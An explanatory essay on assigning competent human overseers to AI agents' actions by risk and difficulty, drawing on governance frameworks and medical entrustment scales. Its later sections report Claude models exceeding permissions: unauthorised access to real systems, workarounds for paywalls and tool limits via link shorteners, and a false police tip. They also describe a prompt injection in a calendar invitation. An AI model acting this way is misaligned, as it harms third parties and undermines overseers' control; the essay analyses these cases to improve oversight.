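# Matching the competence of human overseers to the risk of AI agents' actions

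## What it means for a person to approve an agent's action

An AI agent is a computer system that carries out a task by taking actions, such as running commands, sending messages or changing records in other systems. Once an agent has run a wrong command, something has already changed, whereas a person can ignore a wrong answer from a chatbot. Many organisations that use agents therefore require a person, the overseer, to approve the riskier actions before they happen. This protects people only if the overseer can tell a good action from a bad one, but those who write rules for agents have so far paid much more attention to the actions than to the overseer. Doctors who supervise trainees have long faced a similar problem. They handle it through entrustment, a decision to let someone do a defined task at a stated level of supervision.

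A single example will serve throughout: an agent that looks after the software of an online shop. It can take four actions.

- It can read logs, the running records that programs keep of what they did and where they failed.
- It can restart a service, a program that runs all the time and answers requests, such as the one that takes payments.
- It can deploy a code change to production, which means replacing part of the software that customers are using at that moment.
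- It can delete a production database, for instance the one that holds every order.

Reading logs changes nothing, though the logs may contain customers' details. A restart interrupts payments for perhaps a minute. A bad code change can break the shop until someone restores the old version, and a deleted database can't be recovered without a working backup. These differences are clear enough to start with, though sorting actions into risk classes takes more care.

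### From proposal to execution

*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) separates an agent's model from its harness and its environment. The model is a language model that produces only text, which by itself deletes nothing. The harness is the software around the model. It turns the model's output into a command, checks the command against the permissions it holds, and passes it on to the environment, here the shop's servers and data. The result comes back to the model as more text, the model produces the next step, and the cycle repeats until the task ends. An approval request arises in the harness, after the model has proposed an action and before the environment has changed.

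Suppose the checkout page has become slow, and an engineer asks the agent to find the cause and fix it. The agent reads the logs, which the shop allows without approval, and finds that the payment service keeps opening database connections and never closes them. The model writes a fix of a few lines and proposes to deploy it. Deployments need approval, so the harness holds the command and sends a request to the overseer on duty.

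The design of an approval request determines what the overseer sees. In its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) advises organisations to keep requests short and clear, without long logs or raw data, and to add useful facts such as the risk of the action or a confidence score. For the shop, the request might contain a sentence on what the correction does, the changed lines, the test results and a note on how to undo the correction.

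Every summary leaves something out, though, and the model that proposed the command may also have written the summary. In one of IMDA's case studies, CodeBuddy, a coding agent from the Chinese company Tencent, explains complicated commands in plain language before the user approves them. The sample command makes a compressed backup of a database, and according to the explanation, the original will stay unmodified because the operation only reads. That is true, but by default the backup tool locks the tables while it copies them, so a busy shop might be unable to record orders until the copy is finished. An engineer who knows the tool would ask about the lock, but someone who relies on the explanation would not know to ask.

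If the overseer approves the correction, the harness releases the command, the new code goes live and the result returns to the model. Somebody still has to check that the checkout page is faster. Zhu and Cai argue that this check should compare the system's actual state with the objective, and that asking the same model whether it succeeded is not enough. If the overseer refuses, the command does not run. The model receives the refusal and may propose something else, such as a restart, which would clear the open connections for a few hours but leave the fault in place. Some systems also let the overseer edit the proposal, which IMDA thinks may be more productive when the request concerns a whole plan. IMDA recommends that the system deny the action by default if nobody answers.

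An approval can also outlast the request that prompted it. In CodeBuddy, permission to edit files lasts for one session, while permission to run a command can be permanent for a project. A user who grants permanent permission also approves later actions they won't be shown. Tencent partly addresses this by checking for suspicious variations. For example, if a user has allowed a command that fetches a web page, and a later version also writes an unexpected file, the system can ask again.

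### Approving, monitoring and reviewing afterwards

Approving an action beforehand is only one form of oversight. Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025), in *AI and Human Oversight*, use three terms common in the field. A human in the loop takes part in the decision as it happens. A human on the loop lets the system run, monitors it and steps in when something looks wrong. A human in command keeps the final say over the system as a whole, even where it works autonomously.

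Approving, refusing and monitoring put different demands on a person. To approve an action, the overseer must work out from a description what would happen if it ran. To refuse well, the overseer must also weigh the consequences of doing nothing, such as the checkout page staying slow. An overseer who refuses everything has in effect switched the agent off. When monitoring, the overseer gets no request that would prompt a decision, so they have to notice the problem themselves and stop it in time. IMDA warns that agents may act too fast for this. For example, an agent can issue the command to delete a database before a person has finished reading the alert.

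Reviewing afterwards means reading the record of what the agent did. The reviewer can correct reversible mistakes and tighten the rules for next time, but the review comes too late to prevent the mistakes it finds. Dayos, an automation company whose practice IMDA describes, uses this kind of review for simple requests to its internal IT agent, such as password resets. The agent handles these requests without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks. Dayos considers this acceptable because all of these actions can be reversed. The same arrangement would suit the shop's log reading, but it would not protect against a mistaken deletion.

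When an agent needs approval for every action, its overseers face a constant stream of requests and stop reading them closely. IMDA advises reserving approval for significant steps because of this alert fatigue and because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence shows it is wrong.

### Competence, authority, access and accountability

When an organisation says that a person approves its agent's deployments, it may mean any of four things: that the person is able to judge the action (competence), is permitted to decide (authority), has the information and time to judge this particular request (access), or has to answer for the result (accountability). An organisation can easily provide one of these and assume that it has provided the others.

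At the shop, a visiting database specialist might see at once that the correction will fail under heavy traffic, but have no authority to refuse it. The head of operations may approve any deployment, but has not read code for years. The engineer who wrote the payment service has both the knowledge and the authority, but gets the request on a phone at three in the morning, with a one-line explanation and two minutes to respond. If the deployment takes the shop offline, the investigation will start with whoever approved it.

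Authority is probably the easiest of the four to manage, because computer systems already keep lists of who may do what. IMDA's rule of thumb is that people should not be able to give an agent wider permissions than they hold themselves. This is sensible, and software can enforce it. But under this rule, an employee who may delete the orders database can let the agent delete it, even if the employee doesn't know which other programs depend on it. Kandikatla and Radeljić also use "authority" to mean the independence to question and challenge what an AI system produces. By that standard, an engineer whose manager overrules every refusal has only formal authority.

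An overseer can be held accountable even when the other three are missing, which is unfair to the overseer. Kandikatla and Radeljić repeat a warning from medical ethics about a "moral crumple zone", in which the people in the loop take the blame for failures that began in the AI's opaque behaviour. Part of the remedy is to keep the parties distinct. Zhu and Cai distinguish the person or institution that sets the objective and grants authority, the operator who approves on its behalf, and the people who bear the consequences. The shop's customers would lose their orders, although they neither set the agent's task nor approved its actions.

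### When an overseer is effective

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) take the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk. They argue that a person can reliably do this, and so is an effective overseer, if and only if four conditions hold.

The first condition is causal power, which means the person can make a real difference to the system or its effects. Overseers lack it if the stop button does not work or if nobody in the workplace acts on their decisions. The second is epistemic access, which means knowing enough, though not everything, about the situation, including what the system is doing, what could go wrong, how one could intervene and what would follow. The third is self-control, the ability to choose any of the available courses and carry it through. Lack of sleep can destroy it, and so can a job so dull that a normal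 person's mind wanders. The last is fitting intentions, which means the overseer wants to reduce the risk while giving due weight to other interests. An engineer whose bonus depends on quick releases may meet the first three conditions and still approve a doubtful deployment.

Sterz and colleagues hold that moral responsibility requires causal power, epistemic access and self-control. An overseer is therefore effective, in their view, when they are morally responsible and have fitting intentions. The engineer with the phone at three in the morning could not have known what the change would do, so by this account the engineer was not morally responsible for preventing the failure, even if the company's records imply otherwise. Sterz and colleagues caution against reading this as an account of legal responsibility, which varies between legal systems.

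People's own sense of their role seems to follow a similar pattern. *Don't blame me* (2026) reports an experiment in which overseers who had no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable, and less causally connected to a drone crash, than overseers who had one. How overseers feel does not settle what blame they deserve, but the result suggests that a nominal approval step may not even make the approver feel in charge.

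Making people accountable doesn't reliably make them careful either. Sterz and colleagues expect that it could encourage overseers to pay attention and inform themselves. They also expect that it could backfire if overseers must file a report after every override, because someone without a ready explanation may let a bad output pass. Good intentions are even harder to secure by design. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), a study that builds on these four conditions, acknowledges that designers may be unable to keep out people with bad or conflicting motives, though satisfying work could make good motives more likely.

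Sterz and colleagues deliberately treat competence as something that helps bring about the four conditions, rather than as a fifth condition. By their definition, a competent person knows what to do to accomplish a task and is able to do it. Such a person is more likely to gain epistemic access, keep self-control and use causal power well, while someone without the necessary competence is unlikely to be effective at all.

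This is reasonable as a definition but less helpful to an organisation that has to draw up a duty roster, because epistemic access and self-control vary with the request and the night. Competence lasts longer, so an employer can look for it in advance. Sterz and colleagues also say that effectiveness comes in degrees and that an overseer need only be effective enough for the context. They call how much is enough an important question and leave it open. The answer matters a good deal for an agent whose actions range from reading a log to deleting a database.

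### What current guidance asks of the overseer

Researchers, developers and officials met in Singapore in May 2026 to discuss priorities for AI safety, and afterwards published a consensus with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. It comes with ten principles for managing agents. The last, on human oversight, calls for human decisions at defined points, matched to the risk, reversibility and sensitivity of the action. The organisation that deploys the agent chooses which combination of prior approval, monitoring, batch review and AI-assisted oversight to use. Approval requirements may relax once the agent has proved reliable.

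The contributors warn that people who see too many prompts begin to approve them without scrutiny, and that attackers may deliberately exploit this. But their principle doesn't require the overseer to have any training or expertise, or to be tested on either. It requires the agent to earn its autonomy through a record of performance, but requires no comparable record from the overseer. Kandikatla and Radeljić also match forms of oversight to levels of risk. They want overseers to have rigorous training and regular reviews, but in their scheme the level of risk mainly affects how closely a person is involved.

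Some current guidance does address overseers' competence. IMDA asks organisations to train overseers to recognise common failures, such as inconsistent reasoning or reliance on outdated policies. It also asks them to ensure that overseers have the domain expertise to evaluate the agent's actions, and gives the example of people who lack the engineering knowledge to review software an agent writes for them. It recommends regular audits of how often overseers reject or modify actions and how quickly they respond. Sterz and colleagues note that the EU's AI Act also calls for those who oversee high-risk systems to be competent and trained.

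However, IMDA's advice does not specify which expertise each kind of action requires, how much is enough, or how an organisation could check whether a person has it. At Dayos, for example, the company's agent may diagnose IT problems of moderate severity and propose repairs, but a "qualified engineer" has to sign off before anything runs. A structured assessment covered the severity of the problem, the reversibility of the action and the feasibility of human review, but IMDA's account gives no criteria for "qualified". The online shop could follow all of this advice and still not know whether the engineer who approves restarts is fit to approve the deletion of a database, or what that engineer would have to demonstrate first.

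## Sorting an agent's actions by risk

An organisation has to sort actions into risk classes before it can decide who may approve them. A risk class is a group of actions that the organisation treats alike because an error in any of them would do similar harm and be similarly hard to undo. If restarts and deletions share a class, an engineer who is competent to approve only restarts will end up approving deletions too. The classes shouldn't be too narrow either, because people won't remember a separate rule for every command.

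### What makes an action risky

The most obvious factor is severity, the harm that a mistaken action could do. A bad restart loses the shop some sales, while a bad change to the payment service could charge customers twice. Most deployments go well, so an estimate of severity should be based on a plausible bad deployment rather than an average one.

Reversibility is harder to judge than it seems because undoing a command does not always undo its effects. Suppose a code change makes the shop charge tax on the price before the discount instead of after it. An engineer can restore the old code in minutes, but the shop has already overcharged everyone who bought something in the meantime and has to find and refund them.

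The number of people and systems an action affects can depend on a small detail. A command that deletes one cancelled order may differ from one that deletes all orders only by a short filter at the end. A mistake can also affect other programs that use the same data. If the warehouse takes its packing lists from the orders database, a mistake there stops parcels as well as payments.

Speed of detection matters because harm usually grows until somebody notices it. Customers complain about a broken checkout page within minutes, but the tax error might last until an accountant checks the quarter's figures. Slow detection can also make a reversible action irreversible. If the shop keeps its backups for 30 days and discovers a mistaken deletion on day 40, it can no longer restore the data from them.

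Unlike the other factors, novelty gives the organisation less reason to trust its own estimates of severity, reach and recovery, without making the action itself more harmful. The first deployment to a service that nobody has changed for years deserves more caution than the fiftieth deployment to one that changes daily.

### How published schemes combine the factors

The simplest approach uses only two of these factors. AWS's *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows*, guidance from Amazon's cloud-computing business, sorts actions by impact and reversibility. Low-risk, reversible actions run autonomously. Medium-risk actions also go ahead, but the operator is notified. High-risk or irreversible actions wait for a person's explicit approval. At the shop, the agent could read logs autonomously, a restart would probably trigger a notification, and a deletion would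 need approval.

AWS also recommends automatically filtering out requests that violate set policies, so that reviewers see only the ambiguous ones. This shortens the queue but probably makes the average request harder to judge. AWS wants a record of who made each decision, but doesn't say what that person should know.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) reviews 89 sources on how agents get permission to act and proposes three risk tiers. Low-risk reads go ahead with narrow permissions and a log entry. For medium-risk operations, the server that holds the data must check both the agent's permissions and the user's. Messages to outsiders, permission changes, payments, deletions and deployments are high-risk and need fresh approval from the owner of the authority that the agent is using.

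These tiers mostly follow the type of action, which makes them easy to apply but coarse. Correcting a spelling mistake on the shop's home page is a deployment, so it lands in the same tier as deleting every order. Surapani and colleagues also describe a finer assessment, in which software scores five kinds of risk before each action:

- the action itself, such as whether it reads, writes, deletes or sends something
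- the resource, such as regulated data, a production system or a bank account
- the context, including whether untrusted text influenced the request
- the delegation, meaning whether the agent's authority traces back to a person and is still valid
- the agent's behaviour, such as an unusual destination or sequence of steps

The last of these reflects some of what makes an action novel. The score determines whether an otherwise permitted action needs extra approval or logging, but it can't override a flat prohibition. Surapani and colleagues treat how to calibrate such controls as an open question, so the shop would have to choose its own weights and thresholds.

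*Governed AI-Assisted Engineering* (Kang, 2026) gives a complete set of rules for regulated industries such as banking. The rules sort an agent's coding tasks, rather than its individual commands, into three tiers. In Tier 1, a person approves the agent's approach before it writes anything, and also approves the deployment. In Tier 2, the agent writes and tests the code alone, and a person approves only the deployment. In Tier 3, nobody approves the code beforehand, but monitoring continues after it goes live.

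Each task gets four ratings. Regulatory impact is strategic if the code affects a function that a regulator requires humans to oversee, such as credit approval, and non-strategic otherwise. Customer proximity is direct, indirect or internal. Reversibility is full, partial or absent, depending on whether the company can restore the old code without harming customers. Data sensitivity is personal, business or public. Software then checks the following rules in order and applies the first that fits.

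1. If the regulatory impact is strategic, the task goes to Tier 1.
2. If customer proximity is direct, it goes to Tier 2.
3. If customer proximity is indirect and the data are personal, it goes to Tier 2.
4. If customer proximity is indirect and the change is irreversible, it goes to Tier 2.
5. If confidence in the ratings is below a set threshold, it goes to Tier 1.
6. If the code is linked to a strategic function through other software, it goes to Tier 1 when the link is a single step and to Tier 2 when it is longer.
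7. Otherwise, it goes to Tier 3.

In Kang's fictional bank, changing the threshold for approving loans is a Tier 1 task, updating the transfer screen in the mobile app is Tier 2, and adding a field to an internal log is Tier 3. Because the rules are fixed, two people who agree on the ratings must also agree on the tier, and an auditor can check the result later.

Kang states that raising a risk rating never lowers the level of oversight, but it can under the printed order of the rules. For example, rule 6 assigns Tier 1 to an internal program that feeds directly into credit approval. If customers also used the program directly, rule 2 would apply first and put it in Tier 2, which has less oversight. Similarly, a task with uncertain ratings goes to Tier 1 if it is internal but to Tier 2 if it is customer-facing. Moving rules 5 and 6 ahead of rule 2 would fix both problems.

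The rules can also put a risky action in Tier 3, the lowest tier. Using a script to permanently erase old staff records is an internal, irreversible action that involves a lot of personal data, but none of the first four rules covers it. If the ratings are certain and the action has no link to a strategic function, it goes to Tier 3 by default and the script runs without anyone's approval. This is probably an oversight, since Kang describes Tier 3 as being for tasks whose ratings all indicate low impact.

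The online shop isn't a bank, so its payment service may not count as strategic. If so, a small correction to that service and a script that wipes the order history would both go to Tier 2, because both affect customers directly. The sorting would not reflect the main difference between them, which is how easily each can be reversed.

Kang has no data from real use. The estimate that the scheme would preserve 84 to 97 per cent of coding agents' speed comes from a model that assumes 60 to 80 per cent of tasks belong in Tier 3. A task can move to a lower tier after at least 20 consecutive clean deployments if there have been no anomalies, people rejected fewer than 5 per cent of the proposals and the compliance team agrees. The rejection rate is a doubtful test because it will be low both when the agent's code is good and when reviewers approve everything without reading it, so careless reviewing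 could lead to less oversight.

None of these schemes sorts actions by how quickly problems are detected, although monitoring after deployment may speed up detection. They also don't specify who should approve the actions in each tier.

### How hard the action is to judge

The most important factor in choosing that person is how hard the action is to judge, because this affects how likely the overseer is to get it wrong. Risk concerns what happens if an approval is wrong. A high-risk action may justify a waiting period, a fresh backup or a second approval, but it needs a specialist only if the specialist would notice something others would miss.

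Suppose the agent, still looking for the cause of the slow checkout page, proposes deleting the live orders database to free up space. Losing the database could close the business, but almost any employee could correctly refuse the request. They would need to know that the database holds the shop's current orders and that the shop needs them, but not how the database works.

Compare this with the correction to the payment service, which closes each database connection once a payment is complete. Suppose another part of the program then uses the same connection to send the receipt. Customers would pay but get no receipt, and some would order again. Nothing in the request looks alarming, because the change is a few lines long, the explanation is accurate, and the tests pass, since they don't cover the receipt. To catch the fault, the overseer would have to know how the payment service handles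 its connections, or at least suspect that the tests leave something out.

Technical knowledge helps an overseer predict what a command will do, but the overseer may also need to know the purpose of the task and which other programs, teams and customers depend on what it changes. If the agent proposes to delete a database called "orders_old", a database specialist can confirm that the command will work, but the person who can judge whether it should be deleted may be the accountant who still uses it for tax returns.

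A well-designed request can make the overseer's judgement easier by showing, for example, how many records a command would delete, which programs used the database in the past month, or the result of a trial run on a copy. Improving the request may be easier than finding a better-qualified overseer, but it won't help much where the overseer has to notice that something is missing, as with the untested receipt.

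In their checklist for organisations about to deploy an agent, Surapani and colleagues ask whether the approval request for each high-consequence action is good enough for a non-expert to understand what authority they are lending. This is a useful minimum, but it doesn't establish that the non-expert can judge the action. The head of operations could understand that the agent would change live payment code and still have no idea whether the change is correct.

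Rated on risk and difficulty separately, the shop's four actions come out as follows.

| Action | Risk | Difficulty | Knowledge required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read logs | Low. Nothing changes, but the logs may expose customers' details. | Low | Which logs contain personal data, and where the agent can send what it reads |
| Restart a service | Moderate. Payments stop for about a minute, or longer if the service fails to start. | Low to moderate | What the service does, how busy the shop is, and whether a restart would only hide the fault |
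| Deploy a code change | Moderate to high. The old code is easy to restore, but lost or wrong orders may not be. | Usually high, though low for a change of wording | The programming language, the design of the service, and what the tests leave out |
| Delete a production database | Very high. The shop may lose every order for good. | Usually low, but high if nobody is sure what still uses the database | What the database holds, what depends on it, and whether anyone has successfully restored its backup |

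Deletion carries the most risk, but deployment is usually the hardest to judge. If the shop assigned overseers by risk alone, it might reserve its best engineer for deletions, which are rare and mostly easy to refuse, and leave deployments to someone who can't read the code. The shop should also split a class of actions when some are much harder to judge than others. Changes to wording, payment code and database structure are all deployments, but they call for different knowledge.

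### Where sorting fails

A risk class describes one action at a time, but harmless actions can add up to harm. Suppose the agent restarts the payment service every three hours instead of fixing it. Each restart interrupts payments for a minute, which an overseer might reasonably accept. Over a day the shop loses eight minutes of sales, the fault remains, and nobody has decided that the shop should run this way. A simple remedy is to count the restarts and treat the third in a day as a different kind of request from the first.

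Counting doesn't help when the steps are of different kinds. In Surapani and colleagues' example, an agent reads a sensitive file and then sends an email. The rules may allow each step, but together they leak the file. A personal assistant with access to someone's calendar, location, email and contacts could also work out relationships that none of those sources reveals alone. The review rated ten families of security mechanisms on whether they limit such combinations to what the task needs. Two did so in part, and the other eight did not do so at all. An overseer who sees only the latest request would also miss these combinations, so the request needs to include the relevant earlier steps.

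The effect of an action can also depend on facts that don't appear in the command. A routine command to delete a test database may differ only in the server's name from a disastrous one that deletes the live database. Surapani and colleagues describe a calendar assistant whose user asks for a summary of the week's meetings. One invitation contains a line asking the assistant to send the user's salary details to an outside address. If the agent then proposes to look up the salary, the action looks low-risk by type because it only reads data. The danger is that a stranger's text prompted the lookup, which is why Surapani and colleagues want approval requests to show what influenced the proposed action.

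Sometimes the people in charge are also wrong about the context. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four tests in which the company's Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems. The models' instructions described the setting as a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the open internet. An overseer who believed that description would probably have misclassified the action too, because breaking into a simulated server harms nobody. The mistakes were hard to find afterwards. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and missed an incident from January 2026, which the company found only after identifying more transcripts in August.

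Agents can also misread their permissions or work around them. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reports cases in which Claude got past a restriction to reach data that required a fee or an access token. In other cases, it used link shorteners to get around limits in its web-fetching tool. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Anthropic calls most of the reported behaviour "persistence", meaning that the model works around a restriction instead of stopping when it can't complete a task as given. Fortune also mentions a model that submitted forms to a government website when it should have stopped before submission.

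For this reason, the model should not classify its own actions. AWS recommends enforcing the tiers in software that can block an action before it runs, and Surapani and colleagues argue for a control that is independent of the model. Such a control also needs the right information, as the shortened links show. A short address hides the page it leads to, so a check on the address alone can put the request in the wrong class.

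### The false tip to the Philadelphia police

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic was testing Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its commercial models, by having it invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One page, on a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders, had a form for tips from the public. The model submitted a tip claiming to recall seeing someone who matched the description near the street named on the page, although the page did not describe the killer.

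According to Anthropic's account, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the model's instructions barred it from buying things, opening or signing in to accounts, giving out personal data and submitting anything destructive, but "did not rule out form submissions". Most of these prohibitions cover a type of action, which software could check. "Destructive" describes an effect, so the model had to decide whether a false witness statement counted.

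Sorting actions by type would have handled this case better. Under Surapani and colleagues' tiers, a tip to the police is a message to an outsider and needs a person's approval. But if every web form needed approval, the model would also have to ask before searching a library catalogue, and overseers would soon face many trivial requests. The risk of submitting a form depends on who receives it and what they might do with it. A false murder tip could waste detectives' time or cast suspicion on an innocent person. Since the test used random pages, nobody could have listed the dangerous forms in advance.

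However, the tip would have been easy to judge, because an overseer would have needed no knowledge of programming or police work to see that a language model had not witnessed anything on that street. The test did not require anyone to review the tip, so a better-qualified overseer would have made no difference.

Detection was slow as well. According to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026), Anthropic found the tip in its own test logs on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it. Anthropic told the police on 7 October, and they called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Most of the delay came before Anthropic knew about the tip, so faster reporting alone would have saved only nine days.

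Anthropic says that the cases in its report had minimal real-world impact. This seems right for the tip, since Fortune reports that the police website marked it as spam and never forwarded it to the police. But the spam filter was not part of Anthropic's oversight, and a risk class should reflect the harm a false tip could do if it reached a detective. Anthropic has since switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

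## How entrustment scales decide what a trainee doctor may do

Schemes for sorting an agent's actions into classes don't specify who is fit to approve each class. Teaching hospitals face a similar question about residents, the doctors in specialist training. Many times a day, an attending, the fully qualified doctor responsible for a resident's work, decides whether to do a task, watch the resident do it or leave the room while the resident does it. Many training programmes now make some of these decisions formally, using a written description of each task, a scale of supervision levels and a committee that reviews the evidence on each resident.

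### From competencies to activities

Since about 2000, reformers of medical education have argued that doctors should progress by showing competence, not just by completing a set number of years. Training programmes therefore began to rate residents on broad competencies, such as medical knowledge, communication and professionalism. Olle ten Cate, a professor of medical education in Utrecht, notes in *Entrustment as Assessment* (2016) that supervisors found these ratings difficult to give. The ratings also often didn't show whether a resident could work unsupervised. A supervisor who knows only that a resident communicates well can't tell whether the resident can safely take fluid from a child's spine.

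Ten Cate proposed a different unit of assessment in 2005, the entrustable professional activity (EPA). *The recommended description of an entrustable professional activity* (Ten Cate and Taylor, 2020) defines an EPA as a unit of professional work that supervisors can fully entrust to a trainee once the trainee has shown the competence to do it unsupervised. Managing patients with cataract is one example. An EPA is small enough to observe, assess and certify, whereas a medical licence covers far more work than any one teacher could oversee. Residents can therefore earn permission for one activity well before they finish training.

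A competency is an ability that a person has, whereas an EPA is a piece of work that has to be done, whoever does it. In a surgical department, removing gallbladders is one such piece of work. The surgeon who does it needs several competencies, including manual skill, sound decision-making and the ability to discuss with the patient whether to operate at all.

Ten Cate and Taylor also expect an EPA to contribute to care without anyone having to check the work again. A student nurse who takes a patient's temperature and enters it in the record, without a second check, is doing a very small entrusted activity. A medical student who ranks the possible diagnoses is only practising if a supervisor always reviews the ranking before anyone acts on it. Similarly, the online shop could define, observe and hand over the task of "approving changes to the orders database", whereas "knows databases" only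 describes an engineer.

### The eight parts of a full description

Two supervisors can read the same title and imagine different tasks, so ten Cate and Taylor recommend describing each EPA in eight parts.

1. The title names the work and not the person's ability, as in "Resuscitating unstable patients".
2. The specification lists what the activity includes, and the limitations list situations that the permission does not cover.
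3. The potential risks in case of failure are the harms that could follow if the trainee does the task badly.
4. The most relevant competency domains link the activity to a general framework. Medical expertise is necessary for removing an appendix, for example, but communication matters more when a doctor asks about organ donation.
5. The required knowledge, skills, attitudes and experience may include an exam or a minimum number of supervised procedures.
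6. The information sources are the kinds of evidence that assessors should collect, with a rough number of each.
7. The expected supervision level shows how much independence a trainee should have at each stage of training.
8. The expiry period is how long the permission lasts if the person does not practise the activity.

Without the limitations, colleagues may assume that a permission covers more than anyone has assessed. Surgeons who learn robotic surgery through voluntary courses or coaching may then perform it at their own discretion. Specialists have debated whether to certify them for robotic surgery in general or only for particular operations. The setting matters too, because a resident who manages complicated births unsupervised in a general hospital may need supervision again after moving to a referral centre that takes only the most complex cases.

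Ten Cate and Taylor added the risks in case of failure to an earlier seven-part version. Assessors facing a hard decision often consider only its effect on the trainee, and they tend to promote a struggling trainee when they lack firm grounds to fail them. A list of possible harms reminds assessors of the patients the trainee will treat. For managing cataract, the list includes a tear in the capsule around the lens, a detached retina, psychological stress for the patient and unnecessary costs.

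A supervisor can also use the list to question the trainee. In an entrustment-based discussion, the supervisor finds out whether the trainee knows what to do, has the background knowledge, understands the risks and has a plan for unusual cases. The decision about the trainee therefore takes the risk of the task into account. Ten Cate and Taylor think that even simply asking trainees what they will do when they don't know what to do can be revealing.

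The expiry period exists because people lose skills they don't use. Directors of surgical training have reported marked losses among residents who left the operating theatre for research, usually for one to three years. Some activities need practice every week or month, while a doctor may safely go a few years without practising others, so each EPA may need its own expiry period. Once the permission lapses, the doctor can give up the activity or do it under supervision until others trust them with it again.

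However, a training institution has no power over a qualified doctor who resumes an activity after a long break. Ten Cate and Taylor therefore regard the expiry date as a signal, which a regulator may or may not enforce. An employer that controls access to its own computer systems could more easily enforce an expiry date. At the shop, deletions of production databases would need particular attention, because they are so rare that an overseer could go years without judging one.

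### Five levels of supervision

The expected level in the seventh part comes from a scale that runs from watching to supervising others.

| Level | What the trainee may do | What the supervisor does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Be present and observe, without doing the activity | Does the activity or oversees someone else who does |
| 2 | Do the activity under direct supervision | Stays in the room and steps in when necessary |
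| 3 | Do the activity under indirect supervision | Leaves the room but remains quickly available |
| 4 | Do the activity unsupervised | Provides only distant oversight |
| 5 | Supervise more junior trainees in the activity | Leaves the supervision of those juniors to the trainee |

An entrustment level applies to one person doing one activity. Ten Cate and Taylor illustrate this with the four-year record of a fictional trainee, Jones. At the start of the third year, Jones supervises others in one activity, does another unsupervised, needs a supervisor nearby for a third and needs one in the room for a fourth. A general label such as "senior resident" would hide these differences.

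The numbers on an entrustment scale also need careful interpretation, as ten Cate, Schwartz and Chen explain in *Assessing Trainees and Making Entrustment Decisions* (2020). The levels are ordered but not evenly spaced, and each represents a separate decision. If half of a resident's assessments recommend level 2 and half recommend level 4, the average of 3 doesn't show that the resident is ready for indirect supervision, because the resident may be excellent with simple cases and unsafe with complicated ones.

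The top level matters most for the oversight of AI agents, because an overseer decides whether the agent's attempt should go ahead, which is closer to supervising a task than to doing it. A resident at level 4, who may do a task unsupervised, needs a further decision to reach level 5 and supervise others doing it.

The separation makes sense because a supervisor has to notice someone else's mistake, often with less information than the person doing the work, and judge when to step in. An engineer who writes reliable payment code hasn't yet shown that they would notice the missing receipt in the agent's correction to the payment service.

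### From one night's decision to a lasting permission

Suppose a resident is working towards the EPA "Assessing patients with acute medical presentations". Late one evening, the attending asks the resident to assess and admit a new patient, and says they can discuss the case in the morning if the patient is stable. This is ad hoc entrustment, a decision about one patient on one occasion. The attending decides quickly, partly because somebody has to see the patient, and may decide differently the next night.

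Over the following months, several supervisors collect observations of the resident's work. They can watch the resident with patients, talk through a case, or review written work such as discharge letters. They may also ask nurses, other colleagues and patients for their views. The observations should cover a representative range of cases, and supervisors need more observations if the resident will work unsupervised than if someone will remain close by.

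The number of observations needed depends on the activity. For most of the smaller activities that students learn on the wards, the medical school in Utrecht asks for two recent satisfactory discussions and two recent satisfactory observations, where "satisfactory" means that the teacher would be happy for the student to work under indirect supervision. A minimum number can stop a supervisor from trusting someone too early, but reaching it does not prove that the person is skilled. For colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera, the usual rule was 140 supervised procedures, but in one study that ten Cate and Taylor cite, it took 500 before every trainee reached a 90 per cent success rate.

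The evidence then goes to a clinical competency committee, a group of teachers who review each resident's progress. The committee formally decides what the resident may do in future, a decision researchers call summative entrustment. Its members have to look beyond the circumstances of any one shift, because the permission will apply to other patients and shifts. Ten Cate and Taylor want them to treat the recommended number of observations as a guideline and use their own judgement. They have seen programmes calculate competence from the numbers instead, which harmed the trainees' learning and the quality of the decisions.

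If the committee agrees, it can issue a statement of awarded responsibility or a digital badge. From then on, the resident may see these patients at the stated level of supervision without an attending deciding each time. The statement may have no legal force, but it does more than grade past work. The subtitle of *Entrustment as Assessment* describes entrustment as recognising "the ability, the right, and the duty to act". Residents who feel ready can also ask the committee to consider them for the next level.

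The formal step also protects patients, who have no part in the decision. They often trust a doctor they have never met, simply because the hospital sent that doctor to treat them. In *Theoretical foundations of trust and entrustment in health professions education*, Brian, Holzhausen and colleagues call this presumptive trust and argue that entrustment helps ensure it is justified.

### Help given and supervision needed next time

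Some assessment forms use a retrospective scale, which records how much help the trainee received. On one such form, used in surgery, the supervisor can choose "I needed to be in the room just in case". Other forms use a prospective scale, on which the supervisor recommends how much supervision the trainee should have next time, based on what the supervisor has seen.

Retrospective and prospective forms can produce different ratings for the same operation. An attending may stay in the room because the hospital requires it, while believing that the resident could have managed with someone down the corridor. A retrospective form would record the attending's presence, and a prospective form would record the belief. The prospective form fits the purpose of entrustment better, but it is harder to complete because the supervisor has to estimate the risk of future cases. *Scales, numbers, and words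 to support entrustment decisions about trainees* (Burch, de Graaf and colleagues, 2024) describes a recent shift towards prospective scales and recommends written comments to explain the scores.

Supervisors don't always use a prospective scale as its designers intended. For *EPA-based assessment*, Postmes, Tammer and colleagues (2020) interviewed 12 clinical teachers in and around Utrecht, four to five months after the medical school had introduced such a scale. Several thought about the student's next case, but others only reported what had happened. One teacher wrongly believed she could not recommend indirect supervision for a student she had watched in person. Another always gave level 3 out of habit, because students in that clinic usually examined the child while the teacher talked to the parents.

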